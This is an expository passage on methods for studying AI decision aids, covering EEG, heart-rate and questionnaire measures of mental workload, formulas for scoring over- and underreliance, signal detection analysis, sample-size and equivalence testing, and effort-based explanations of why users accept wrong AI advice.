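Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp. Software filters the signal, removes the traces of eye movements and measures its strength in different frequency bands. When people hold more in working memory, theta activity (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) tends to rise at the front of the head, and alpha activity (about 8 to 13 cycles per second) tends to fall over the parietal region, further back. The ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha should therefore rise with mental load.

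People's theta-to-alpha ratios differ a lot even at rest, so researchers compare each person with their own resting baseline. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as ln(task ratio / resting ratio), where ln is the natural logarithm. If theta rises from 6 units at rest to 9 during the task and alpha falls from 6 to 4.5, the ratio goes from 1 to 2, and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means no change from rest.

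Schutz and colleagues recorded 11 students who programmed with a chatbot in one session and with an AI agent that edited the files itself in the other. Each student worked once on their own project and once on an unfamiliar program. Median load was higher with the agent in both cases, at 0.94 against 0.67 on their own projects and 0.49 against 0.25 on the unfamiliar program. These data are limited, since the 0.94 comes from only three people (two of the five recordings failed) and different people used the chatbot on their own projects. Schutz and colleagues therefore describe the differences without testing them statistically. The study also had no session without AI, so it can't show whether either tool saved effort.

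Burelli and colleagues did make that comparison. Sixty students in Italy and Denmark each did two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The theta/alpha ratio was lower with ChatGPT, but when the researchers analyzed the tasks separately, the difference appeared only in the first. In the second, students using ChatGPT blinked more instead. Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs of lower load, although neither appeared in both tasks. Even in the first task, having ChatGPT explained only about 4% of the variation in the ratio.

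These results don't contradict the code-reading experiment, in which AI slowed reactions, because the tasks differed. ChatGPT could do much of the programming in Burelli and colleagues' tasks, while White and colleagues' students still had to understand the code themselves and also had to read the chatbot's responses.

The popular claim that AI makes people think less relies heavily on brain measures, especially a 2025 EEG study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues. As Burelli and colleagues summarize it, people writing with a language model showed weaker connectivity (less coordinated activity between brain areas) than people using a search engine or no tool. Such a difference in brain activity during a task is consistent with lower mental engagement, but it can't show whether the missing thought was worth having. A person who divides two large numbers on a calculator presumably also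 thinks less than one who does it on paper. A single session also can't show that people have become less able to think without the tool.

High load is equally ambiguous. Schutz and colleagues' participants read the code in about a third of their checking rounds with the agent and about two-thirds with the chatbot, yet their measured load was higher with the agent. They were working hard on describing what they wanted and trying out the running program. For a decision aid, a low ratio on cases where the AI is right may mean that the aid is working as intended. It becomes worrying if users also accept the advice when the AI is wrong, which researchers can tell only from their decisions.

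EEG is also awkward to use. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) used it to judge how hard people found noisy images. The researchers had to allow exactly six seconds per decision, keep participants as still as possible and avoid text. Schutz and colleagues lost three participants because the headset wouldn't fit, two of them because of their hair, so the equipment can affect who is in the sample. EEG is worth the trouble in laboratory research on when load rises and falls within a decision, but seldom for choosing between two versions of a loan screen.

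### Heart rate and skin conductance

A wristband can record the pulse and how well the skin conducts electricity. Average heart rate changes with every movement, so researchers often look at variation in the time between beats. One common score, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 820 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 20 and −30, their squares average 650, and the score is about 25 milliseconds. A real recording needs far more beats. Mental effort tends to lower the score, but stress, posture and breathing also affect it.

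Skin conductance rises when people sweat. Researchers separate its slowly changing overall level from the brief peaks, which they can count or measure by height. The signal reflects arousal of any kind, so a peak may come from a user's surprise at noticing that the AI is wrong or annoyance at a pop-up.

Burelli and colleagues had two heart scores and three skin scores for the 34 participants in Italy, and none differed significantly between working with ChatGPT and working without it. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference, but it compared 20-minute tasks with and without a powerful tool, and adding a scaffold to an aid probably makes a smaller difference. Wristbands make more sense for following stress over a long shift than for comparing scaffolds.

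### When the measures disagree

Ratings, performance and bodily or second-task measures can move in different directions, which researchers call dissociation. In White and colleagues' study, for example, AI slowed the students' reactions by 11.2%, but neither their raw TLX scores nor their answers to a single question about difficulty changed significantly. Their average scores on the questions about the code were 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

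White and colleagues conclude that the students did not accurately perceive their own effort. That is possible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The students filled in the TLX after answering the questions, so their ratings also covered several minutes without the chatbot. With 20 people and one rating per task, the questionnaire could also have missed a modest change, whereas the reaction times came from about 8,000 responses. Scores on the questions were so high that they had little room to improve. Slower reactions may also partly reflect switching between two screens, which takes attention but may not feel like hard thought.

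Measures don't always come apart. In the driving study, people's ratings broadly matched their responses to the vibration.

A sensible rule is to let each measure answer only its own question. A slow reaction can't prove people's ratings of mental demand wrong. It shows that they had less attention to spare. Before interpreting a disagreement, a researcher should check that the measures covered the same period, that each could have detected a change, and that nothing other than effort had affected them. If the disagreement survives, its direction matters:

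- If reactions slow but ratings stay the same, the extra load may do no harm at a quiet desk, but it could matter on a busy ward.
- If ratings rise but reactions don't slow, the scaffold may be irritating people or making them doubt themselves. That is still a cost, and it may lead them to stop using the aid.
- If load rises while performance holds steady, people may be working harder to keep up, and their decisions could suffer when they are tired.

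Combining everything into one "effort score" would hide all of these differences.

### Forecasting the ratings with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues propose a way to estimate TLX scores before anyone has done the task. In their method, Synthetic TLX, an AI agent plays the part of a user and then fills in the questionnaire.

The researchers compared the agents' forecasts with their 162 participants' ratings of the email, shopping and mystery tasks. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some only read the materials, while others did the task, for example by clicking through the live website. The researchers also varied whether the model rated the work as an AI or in the role of a person. Forecasts were closest to the human ratings when the agent did the task and took the role of a person. For the mystery task, the correlation reached 0.834.

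That figure slightly overstates how well the method works. It comes from comparing 54 pairs of averages across all six TLX items. An agent could score quite well just by rating mental demand above physical demand for solving a mystery on a screen, even if it couldn't tell a good design from a bad one.

The forecasts were also sometimes far too low. For the basic email task, people's ratings averaged 48 out of 100, while the best-performing type of agent gave about 10. Kuo and colleagues reduced such gaps by fitting a line that converts agents' scores into human ones. But they fitted and tested the line on the same ratings, so it would probably do worse on a new task. Fitting it also still requires human ratings.

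The agents correctly forecast that added complexity and added clutter would both raise workload, but they sometimes ranked the two in the wrong order, which is their most serious failure for anyone designing a scaffold. On the shopping website, people gave the cluttered version an average of 33 and the complex version 26, while the best type of agent gave them 25 and 31. The agents had overlooked one of the main annoyances, that product names appeared only when the pointer was over the picture. The agents also reversed the order in the email task, where the human difference was small, and it stayed reversed when the researchers tried Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5. A designer who used the agents to choose between a scaffold that requires more thought and one that clutters the screen could therefore pick the wrong one.

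The agents' ratings also varied much less than people's. Running the simulation another hundred times would make the forecast look more precise without revealing which users find the scaffold exhausting.

People can also mispredict their own workload. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that working with AI would be less mentally demanding than people who did the work reported. If mental demand is what people report after doing a task, any forecast is a guess about those reports. Kuo and colleagues present the method as a way to improve a design before a user study, which is a good use for it. If an agent gets stuck on a confusing prompt, designers can fix the prompt before participants see it.

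## Scoring reliance and telling better judgment from general caution

Knowing how much effort a scaffold takes is of little use without knowing whether people made better use of the advice. A researcher can score that from a log of the advice, the users' final answers and the correct answers:

- Overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice
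- Accuracy = correct final answers ÷ all final answers

A hypothetical aid for yes-or-no decisions gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases. One group uses the aid alone, a second uses it with scaffold A, and a third uses it with scaffold B.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No scaffold** | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 76 + 6 = 82 |
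| **Scaffold A** | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| **Scaffold B** | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 74 + 12 = 86 |

Both scaffolds cut overreliance from 70% to 40%, so they look equally good on that measure alone. But scaffold A also raised underreliance from 5% to 20%, and accuracy fell. Its users would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, which would have given 80% accuracy. Scaffold B raised underreliance only to 7.5%, and accuracy rose.

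The sums are this simple only because rejecting wrong advice in a yes-or-no decision always gives the right answer. In the meal task, a user could reject a bad substitute and pick another bad one, so a study with more than two options has to report accuracy separately.

### Scores that need the user's own answer

To find out whether the advice changed anyone's mind, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer, see the advice and then answer again. They score only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

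- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose scaffold A makes people answer before seeing the advice, and 70% of their first answers are right. In the 80 cases with right advice, they start out wrong in 24 and switch in 8 of those, so RAIR is 33%. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, they start out right in 14 and keep their answer in 12 of those, so RSR is 86%. They accept wrong advice eight times, but in six of those cases they had already made the same mistake.

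The same decisions can produce different figures for "overreliance". The formula at the start of this section gives 40%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the number of right answers people abandoned by all cases of initial disagreement, which gives 2 ÷ 38, or 5%. Their formula for underreliance gives 42%, compared with 20% using this section's formula. Comparing percentages across studies therefore requires checking their denominators first.

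Tasks with more than two options need further scoring rules. Zhang and colleagues had participants choose among four labels for each noisy image. They excluded cases in which people switched to an answer that was neither their first one nor the AI's. They counted it as overreliance when people switched from one wrong answer to another that the AI suggested.

RAIR and RSR are only informative as a pair, because a stubborn user gets a high RSR without any skill. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR 29.6%, so people switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and 29.6% of those where it was right. They mostly kept their first answers and could hardly tell right advice from wrong, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize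 wrong advice. When the aid highlighted the words behind its answer, the switching rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, which is better but still modest evidence of judgment.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance to switch in a much larger analysis, covering ten datasets and over 41,000 decisions on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

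If one score rises while the other falls, people's general willingness to switch has probably changed. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based only on the features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that RSR was far lower on images that demanded more mental work, as judged from the EEG, while RAIR did not change significantly. People gave in to wrong advice more often on these images but didn't adopt noticeably more of the right advice, so their judgment was worse.

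### How a first answer changes the study

One of the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested makes people answer before they see the advice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is known to reduce overreliance and make the aid less pleasant to use. If every group in a study answers first, the "plain" aid already has a scaffold, and the comparison shows only what a second one adds. The comparison also leaves out the mental demand of answering first, because every group bears it.

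Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice, and only four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may also anchor on their first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) raise this risk in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and point out that in many real decisions, people make no separate judgment before seeing the AI's. They reanalyzed an image-labeling experiment that had been run both with and without a first answer. Asking for one brought the share of advice people accepted closer to the share that was right, but lowered their final accuracy.

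Most studies of scaffolds would do better to show the advice from the start and use overreliance and underreliance as the main scores. A separate group that does the same cases without AI can show how often people make the AI's mistakes on their own, though not which individuals would have made them. RAIR and RSR are best suited to an aid that will ask users for a first answer in daily use. Researchers who want to use them for another kind of aid should test the first-answer version in a separate group.

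### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Scaffolds A and B had the same effect on wrong advice, but for different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can tell those reasons apart. It assumes that each piece of advice strikes the user as more or less convincing, and that the user accepts any advice convincing enough to pass a threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. Discrimination is how far apart right and wrong advice are, on average, in how convincing the user finds them. It doesn't depend on where the user sets the threshold.

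Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas. With H as the share of right advice accepted and F as the share of wrong advice accepted, they become:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In spreadsheets, it is NORM.S.INV. A d′ of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting.

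| | z(H) | z(F) | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No scaffold** | 1.645 | 0.524 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| **Scaffold A** | 0.842 | −0.253 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| **Scaffold B** | 1.440 | −0.253 | 1.69 | −0.59 |

Scaffold A raised the threshold but barely changed discrimination, so its users were more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong. Scaffold B also raised the threshold, but it increased discrimination by half, so its users could direct most of their added caution at incorrect advice.

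The calculation assumes that how convincing the advice seems follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong advice. Testing that assumption takes more than one pair of acceptance rates, but it can be done by asking people how confident they are in each decision. If the spreads differ, a change in threshold alone can look like a small change in discrimination, so a difference as small as that between 1.12 and 1.10 isn't evidence that discrimination changed.

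Schoeffer and colleagues offer a score that doesn't need bell curves. It places people's accuracy on a scale from the worst (0) to the best (1) they could have achieved given how often they accepted the advice. People with no scaffold accepted 90 of the 100 suggestions, so they could have got anywhere from 70 to 90 answers right. They got 82 right, which scores 0.60. People with scaffold A accepted 72, which made the possible range 52 to 92, and their 76 correct answers also score 0.60. Scaffold B scores 0.67. By both methods, scaffold B improved judgment and scaffold A did not.

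Schoeffer and colleagues also work out how accurate people would be if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong. If people accept a share *a* of the advice and the AI is right with probability *p*, their expected accuracy is *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*). For people who accept 90% of the advice from the invented aid, this is 74%, well below the 82% they achieved. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Liu and colleagues and found that participants did no better than this baseline. The participants accepted 85.9% of the advice from an AI that was right about 67% of the time, and they scored 61.5%, compared with the 62.5% expected by chance.

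Accuracy can also rise with little improvement in judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The basic version of the aid gave only a verdict, while the richest added explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Accuracy was 61.8% with the basic version and 66.9% with the richest. With the richest version, people accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but also more of the wrong advice (about 65% against 56%). By the formula above, d′ was about 0.31 with the basic version and 0.38 with the richest, so most of the gain came from a lower threshold for accepting advice. This is scaffold A in reverse, and it raised accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time.

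Benk and Miller used the same formulas differently. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and counted a hit when someone spotted a theme that was there, whether or not the AI had suggested it. They could therefore also score a group without AI. All three versions that included a recommendation lowered the threshold for saying yes, with no significant effect on discrimination. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", but people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. This threshold for saying yes isn't comparable to a threshold for accepting advice.

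### Scoring discrimination from few cases

Calculating d′ for each person can be impossible when there are few cases. Someone who accepts all four pieces of wrong advice has an acceptance rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, four out of four becomes 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%.

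However, the correction can give a positive d′ to a user who doesn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. If a user accepts all 20 suggestions, 16 right and 4 wrong, the corrected acceptance rates are 97.1% and 90%, which gives a d′ of 0.61.

A better method is to fit a single statistical model to all the decisions in the study. The model predicts whether the user accepts the advice, based on whether the advice is right, whether there is a scaffold, and the interaction between the two. It also allows for differences between people and between cases. The interaction shows whether the scaffold changed discrimination. The car study included a test of this kind, and showing the separate verdicts did not have a detectably different effect on acceptance of right and wrong advice (p = 0.908).

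### When general caution pays

Scaffold A would be a good choice for a less accurate AI. Compared with no scaffold, its users reject an extra 15% of the right advice and an extra 30% of the wrong advice. If p is the share of advice that is right, they lose 0.15 × p in accuracy and gain 0.30 × (1 − p), so their accuracy improves overall only when p is below two thirds.

| AI is right in | Accepting everything | No scaffold | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
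|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 76.3% |
| 67% of cases | 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| 80% of cases | 80% | 82% | 76% | 86% |
| 95% of cases | 95% | 91.8% | 79% | 90.9% |

With a very accurate AI, even scaffold B lowers accuracy slightly, because there are so few mistakes to catch. These figures give both kinds of error equal weight, though one is often more harmful than the other. They also rest on the doubtful assumption that people accept the same shares of right and wrong advice however good the AI is. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to overrely on a highly skilled AI and underrely on a less skilled one.

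### Setting up the study

The table shows that a scaffold's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the share of wrong advice. The AI in the hotel review experiment was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Scaffold A would improve accuracy by 7.5 points in a study like that, but reduce it by 6 points in an office where the AI was right 80% of the time.

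Studies of overreliance usually have too few cases of wrong advice, so adding more helps. But people may notice the mistakes and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The safest choice is to match the AI's real error rate and give each person more cases. If that takes too long, the researcher can include extra wrong advice, report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately, and use them to estimate accuracy at the real error rate. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way if the AI made fewer mistakes.

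With 20 cases and an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person sees only four pieces of wrong advice, so their overreliance score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If someone's true rate is 40%, chance alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 24 points, compared with about 12 points if they saw 16 pieces of wrong advice. Ten or more pieces of wrong advice per person is a reasonable target for a scaffold study, but it requires at least 50 cases at a realistic error rate.

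With only a few cases, it is also easy to mistake luck for skill. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in 7 out of 10 cases and a user who accepts 7 of its suggestions at random. The user has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

The cases need to vary. In the car study, participants hardly differed in accuracy once the statistical model accounted for the listings, but the listings differed a great deal. If everyone sees the same four wrong suggestions, the result may reflect those four more than the scaffold. The car study drew each person's 16 listings from a pool of 64, of which 16 came with wrong advice, but one of its comparisons between types of listing still used only eight cases with wrong advice for each type.

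Four groups can answer most of the questions about a scaffold:

- People without AI show how accurate and how demanding the work is unaided. If they score 70%, then scaffold A still helps compared with having no aid, although it does worse than the plain aid.
- People with the plain aid show whether the scaffold changes anything.
- People with the aid and a simple delay spend about as much extra time as the scaffold takes, but without its questions or prompts.
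- People with the scaffold complete the comparison.

A scaffold that asks questions also slows people down, so the delay group is needed to tell whether the questions or the extra time helped. In Benk and Miller's experiment, for instance, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. A pilot study can show how long the delay should be. Because a delay is itself a forcing function, it can't replace the plain aid as the baseline.

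A minimum viewing time in every group, such as the 20 seconds per listing in the car study, stops people from rushing, but some can still take longer than others. Adjusting for time statistically afterwards is not a good substitute either, because the scaffold partly determines how long people take.

### How many people to recruit

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each group needs about 16 people divided by the square of the effect size. The effect size here is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation between people, and is unrelated to d′. A sample of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

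The rule can also be used to calculate the smallest difference a study can reliably detect. With 50 people per group, this is the square root of 16 ÷ 50, or about 0.57 standard deviations. With 18 per group, it is about 0.94. If ratings of mental demand have a standard deviation of 20 points, these differences are about 11 and 19 points on the 100-point scale. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 256 people per group. A small study of a scaffold that asks questions could therefore easily miss a rise in mental demand that users would care about.

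The car study is a good model for reporting this. Its accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points between people, and with 60 people per group it could reliably detect a difference of 5.93 points between two groups, which is close to the figure the rule gives. The paper treats smaller observed differences as limits on how large an effect might be, rather than as evidence that there was none.

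A study needs far fewer participants if everyone tries both versions. If each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, a study of 25 people can detect a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, which would take 100 people if each tried only one version. But habits may carry over. Someone who has just answered questions about the advice for 50 cases may keep asking them silently after the questions are removed, which would make the scaffold look less effective than it is.

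More cases per person also help, because they reduce the part of the standard deviation that comes from chance. Suppose people's true overreliance rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. A study with 50 people per group could detect a difference in overreliance of about 16 points if each person saw four cases with wrong advice, and about 11 points if each saw 16. A change in discrimination is usually harder to detect than one in overreliance, because the researcher has to show that the scaffold affected wrong advice more than right advice.

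### Why a non-significant difference is not equal load

Suppose a scaffold raises average mental demand by 4 points, with 18 people per group and a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 18 points, so the data are compatible with the scaffold making the work slightly easier or much harder. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the scaffold added no load.

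The same mistake is common with accuracy. Benk and Miller write that performance "remains identical" across their designs, but they found only that the difference was not statistically significant. Their data may well rule out a large difference, but that is a different claim, which needs its own test.

In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then tests whether the true difference lies within it. This usually takes two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% on one side.

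The next table keeps the observed rise at 4 points and sets the margin at 10.

| People per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −9.5 to 17.5 | −7.3 to 15.3 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 100 | −1.6 to 9.6 | −0.7 to 8.7 | Equivalent within 10 points |
| 400 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 1.7 to 6.3 | A real rise, but smaller than the margin |

The last row is consistent because a large study can show both that a scaffold adds load and that the added load is too small to matter.

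The result depends on the margin, so the researcher has to set it before seeing the data and explain it in terms of the job. Ten points on the mental demand item might be acceptable for someone who makes three decisions a day but far too much for someone who makes 200. A smaller margin also requires more people. If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test needs about 17 divided by the squared margin in each group, with the margin in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 70 people per group for a margin of 10 points and about 275 for 5 points. The test needs more people if the scaffold does add a little load.

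It isn't a problem if a scaffold makes the work easier, so a designer can often drop the test that rules out a large fall in demand and check only whether the top of the 90% interval is below the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Berger and colleagues applied a Bayesian version of the same idea to accuracy. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They treated differences within 1 percentage point as negligible. The separate procedure was 4.45 points more accurate overall, and the 95% interval, 3.73 to 5.27, lay entirely outside that range.

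Claims about underreliance need the same treatment. Scaffold B raised underreliance from 5% to 7.5%, an increase that would almost certainly not be statistically significant in a small study. A researcher who wanted to claim that B reduces overreliance without making people reject more good advice would have to state how much extra rejection is tolerable and show that the true increase is smaller.

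## Why scaffolds can add effort and make users reject good advice

Two scaffolds can reduce overreliance equally but differ greatly in how often they lead users to reject good advice. A scaffold that makes mistakes easier to spot should cause few such rejections, while one that makes advice harder to accept may lead users to return to their own worse answers. Most explanations of this difference start from people's dislike of mental effort.

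### How unpleasant thinking is

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which healthy adults had filled in the NASA-TLX, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. It compared each task's average effort rating with its average frustration rating, which it used as a measure of negative feeling. Tasks rated one point higher on effort were rated 0.85 points higher on frustration, on average (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

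The link held for people with and without a university education, for tasks with and without feedback, and whether or not people could decide how to do the work. Of the 15 factors the researchers tested, only continent made a significant difference. The link was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, but still clear.

If the figure applied to decision aids, a scaffold that raises effort by 10 points would raise frustration by 8.5. That is a rough guide at best, because the analysis compared different tasks rather than the same task with and without a scaffold. Tasks that take more effort may also frustrate people because they fail at them more often. And most participants received the same pay however hard they worked, so some may have been annoyed at the pay rather than the thinking, a possibility David and colleagues discuss. That doesn't make the result less relevant to a loan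 officer, whose salary also stays the same when the bank adds a scaffold.

The main objection in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid, 2026), a published reply, is that the effort item measures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people thought. This is a serious problem for the general claim that thinking is unpleasant, because someone who thinks intensely about a meal and soon sees the answer may not mind. Grund and colleagues add that the tasks may not have included thinking that people chose to do. Theories of motivation predict that such thinking feels better the more effort people put into it. This second objection matters less here, since a scaffold imposes thinking on people who didn't ask for it.

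People do choose demanding activities such as chess. David and colleagues suggest that players put up with the effort for the rewards of winning and feeling competent. They apply the same explanation to people high in need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Such people may value the rewards of thinking more, or earn them more often, and still find the effort itself unpleasant. The meta-analysis didn't test this because need for cognition was not among the 15 factors.

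### Accepting, checking or doing it alone

If people will put in effort when the benefit is worth it, overreliance may be a choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that a person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice or accept it unchecked, and tends to pick whichever option gives the most benefit for the effort. They don't assume that people do this consciously.

A formula can express a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the decision is yes or no, a right answer is worth *B* to the user, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Checking the advice always reveals whether it is right, and takes time and effort worth *c* to the user.

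- Accepting without checking is worth *p* × *B* on average.
- Checking is worth *B* − *c*.
- Doing the task alone is worth *q* × *B* − *d*, where *q* is the user's own accuracy and *d* is the cost of the work.

Checking the AI's answer is better than accepting it only if the effort of checking, *c*, is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is right and *B* is the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worthwhile when the effort is equivalent to less than 2 points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to half a point. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate AI, although each of its mistakes does as much harm as before.

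Designers can lower *c* by marking the AI's mistakes, or raise *B* by offering a bonus for right answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions instead make relying on the AI harder. If checking still takes a lot of effort, users may do the task alone, which leads to underreliance. A user who is right 70% of the time alone would contradict 30% of the AI's right advice, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

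Some forcing functions don't fit this description. A mandatory 30-second wait adds the same delay whatever the user does afterwards, so it doesn't make accepting less attractive relative to checking. It may still encourage checking, because users can no longer save those 30 seconds by accepting at once.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues developed the account and tested it in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50.

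Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route as an explanation, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

| Study | People | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Task difficulty** | 340 | Maze size, with or without a highlighted route | Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes (1.74; 0.89 to 2.76) but not detectably in easy or medium ones |
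| **2. Harder explanations** | 340 | Highlighted or written route | Overreliance was lower with highlights in medium mazes (1.63; 0.56 to 2.78) and hard mazes (1.63; 0.69 to 2.57) |
| **3. Easier explanations** | 286 | Five versions of the aid, all with hard mazes | Overreliance fell to 0% when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| **4. Pay** | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | Overreliance was lower at 50 cents (0.93; 0.41 to 1.46) |
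| **5. Effort discounting** | 76 | Maze size, or highlighted against written route | People gave up more pay for highlights in harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written routes |

The rows add up to more than 731 because the second and third studies reused data from people in earlier ones. The figures in brackets are estimated differences with 95% intervals. They appear to be log-odds, in which case 1.74 means the odds of accepting wrong advice in hard mazes were almost six times as high without highlights as with them.

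The first study also found that people given no explanation overrelied more in medium mazes than in easy ones. This fits the account, because a larger maze takes more work to solve or check, while accepting an answer takes the same effort in either. Highlights probably made little difference in easy mazes because people could see the way out at a glance.

Written routes neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with no explanation, at any maze size. This counts against the theory that any explanation makes people trust an AI more, since overreliance would then have risen. It also shows that an explanation does little to reduce overreliance if using it takes as much work as solving the problem.

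The 0% in the third study is limited evidence because only 15 people saw the blue routes, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. The blue section also marked the mistake for them, which an aid can do only if it has already detected the error in its advice.

Effort discounting measures effort by how much people will give up to avoid it. In the fifth study, participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an added explanation for 50. If they turned down the explanation, the next offer for doing the maze with it rose to 75 credits. If they then accepted, the offer fell to 62.5. It was adjusted this way over five choices. A person whose offer ended at 70 credits was willing to give up 30 for the explanation.

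In medium mazes, participants valued highlights 17 credits more than in easy mazes and 19 credits more than written routes. At 10 cents per 100 credits in the medium mazes, the preference for highlights over written routes was worth only about 2 cents a maze, but the method could be very useful for testing scaffolds. A researcher could offer users 100 credits per case with a scaffold and fewer without it. A user who would accept 80 credits to work without the scaffold would be giving up 20 credits a case to avoid its burden. That figure reflects what users would do as well as how they felt.

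Together, the studies are good evidence that the effort of checking and the reward affect overreliance. They are much weaker evidence about underreliance, because Vasconcelos and colleagues analyzed only overreliance and, as an extra, accuracy. They also assumed that larger mazes and written routes took more effort, and did not measure mental demand directly. Few real explanations fully prove the answer the way a route through a maze does.

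### Later tests of the account

An explanation can be easy to understand without helping people check whether the advice is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports an experiment with 274 people in which no style of explanation improved reliance over advice alone. Explanations that included examples, which were similar cases with known answers, seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more wrong advice. Such examples can make a prediction understandable without showing that it is correct, whereas anyone who understood the route in the mazes could also see whether it was right.

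*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, draws the same distinction between cues that make an answer easier to verify and cues that make it look more authoritative. In a large controlled experiment it describes, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from language models. Citing sources was associated with less overreliance, and so were inconsistencies within the explanations of wrong answers.

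Making checking easier may also not be enough in a workplace where people copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who could see how their peers used an AI. When verification took less effort, the harm from poor reliance did not fall. Making verification visible to others led almost everyone to verify, while making unverified use visible had the opposite effect. The simulation used no human data, so it shows what could happen if people imitate one another as modeled.

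### Two kinds of hard decision

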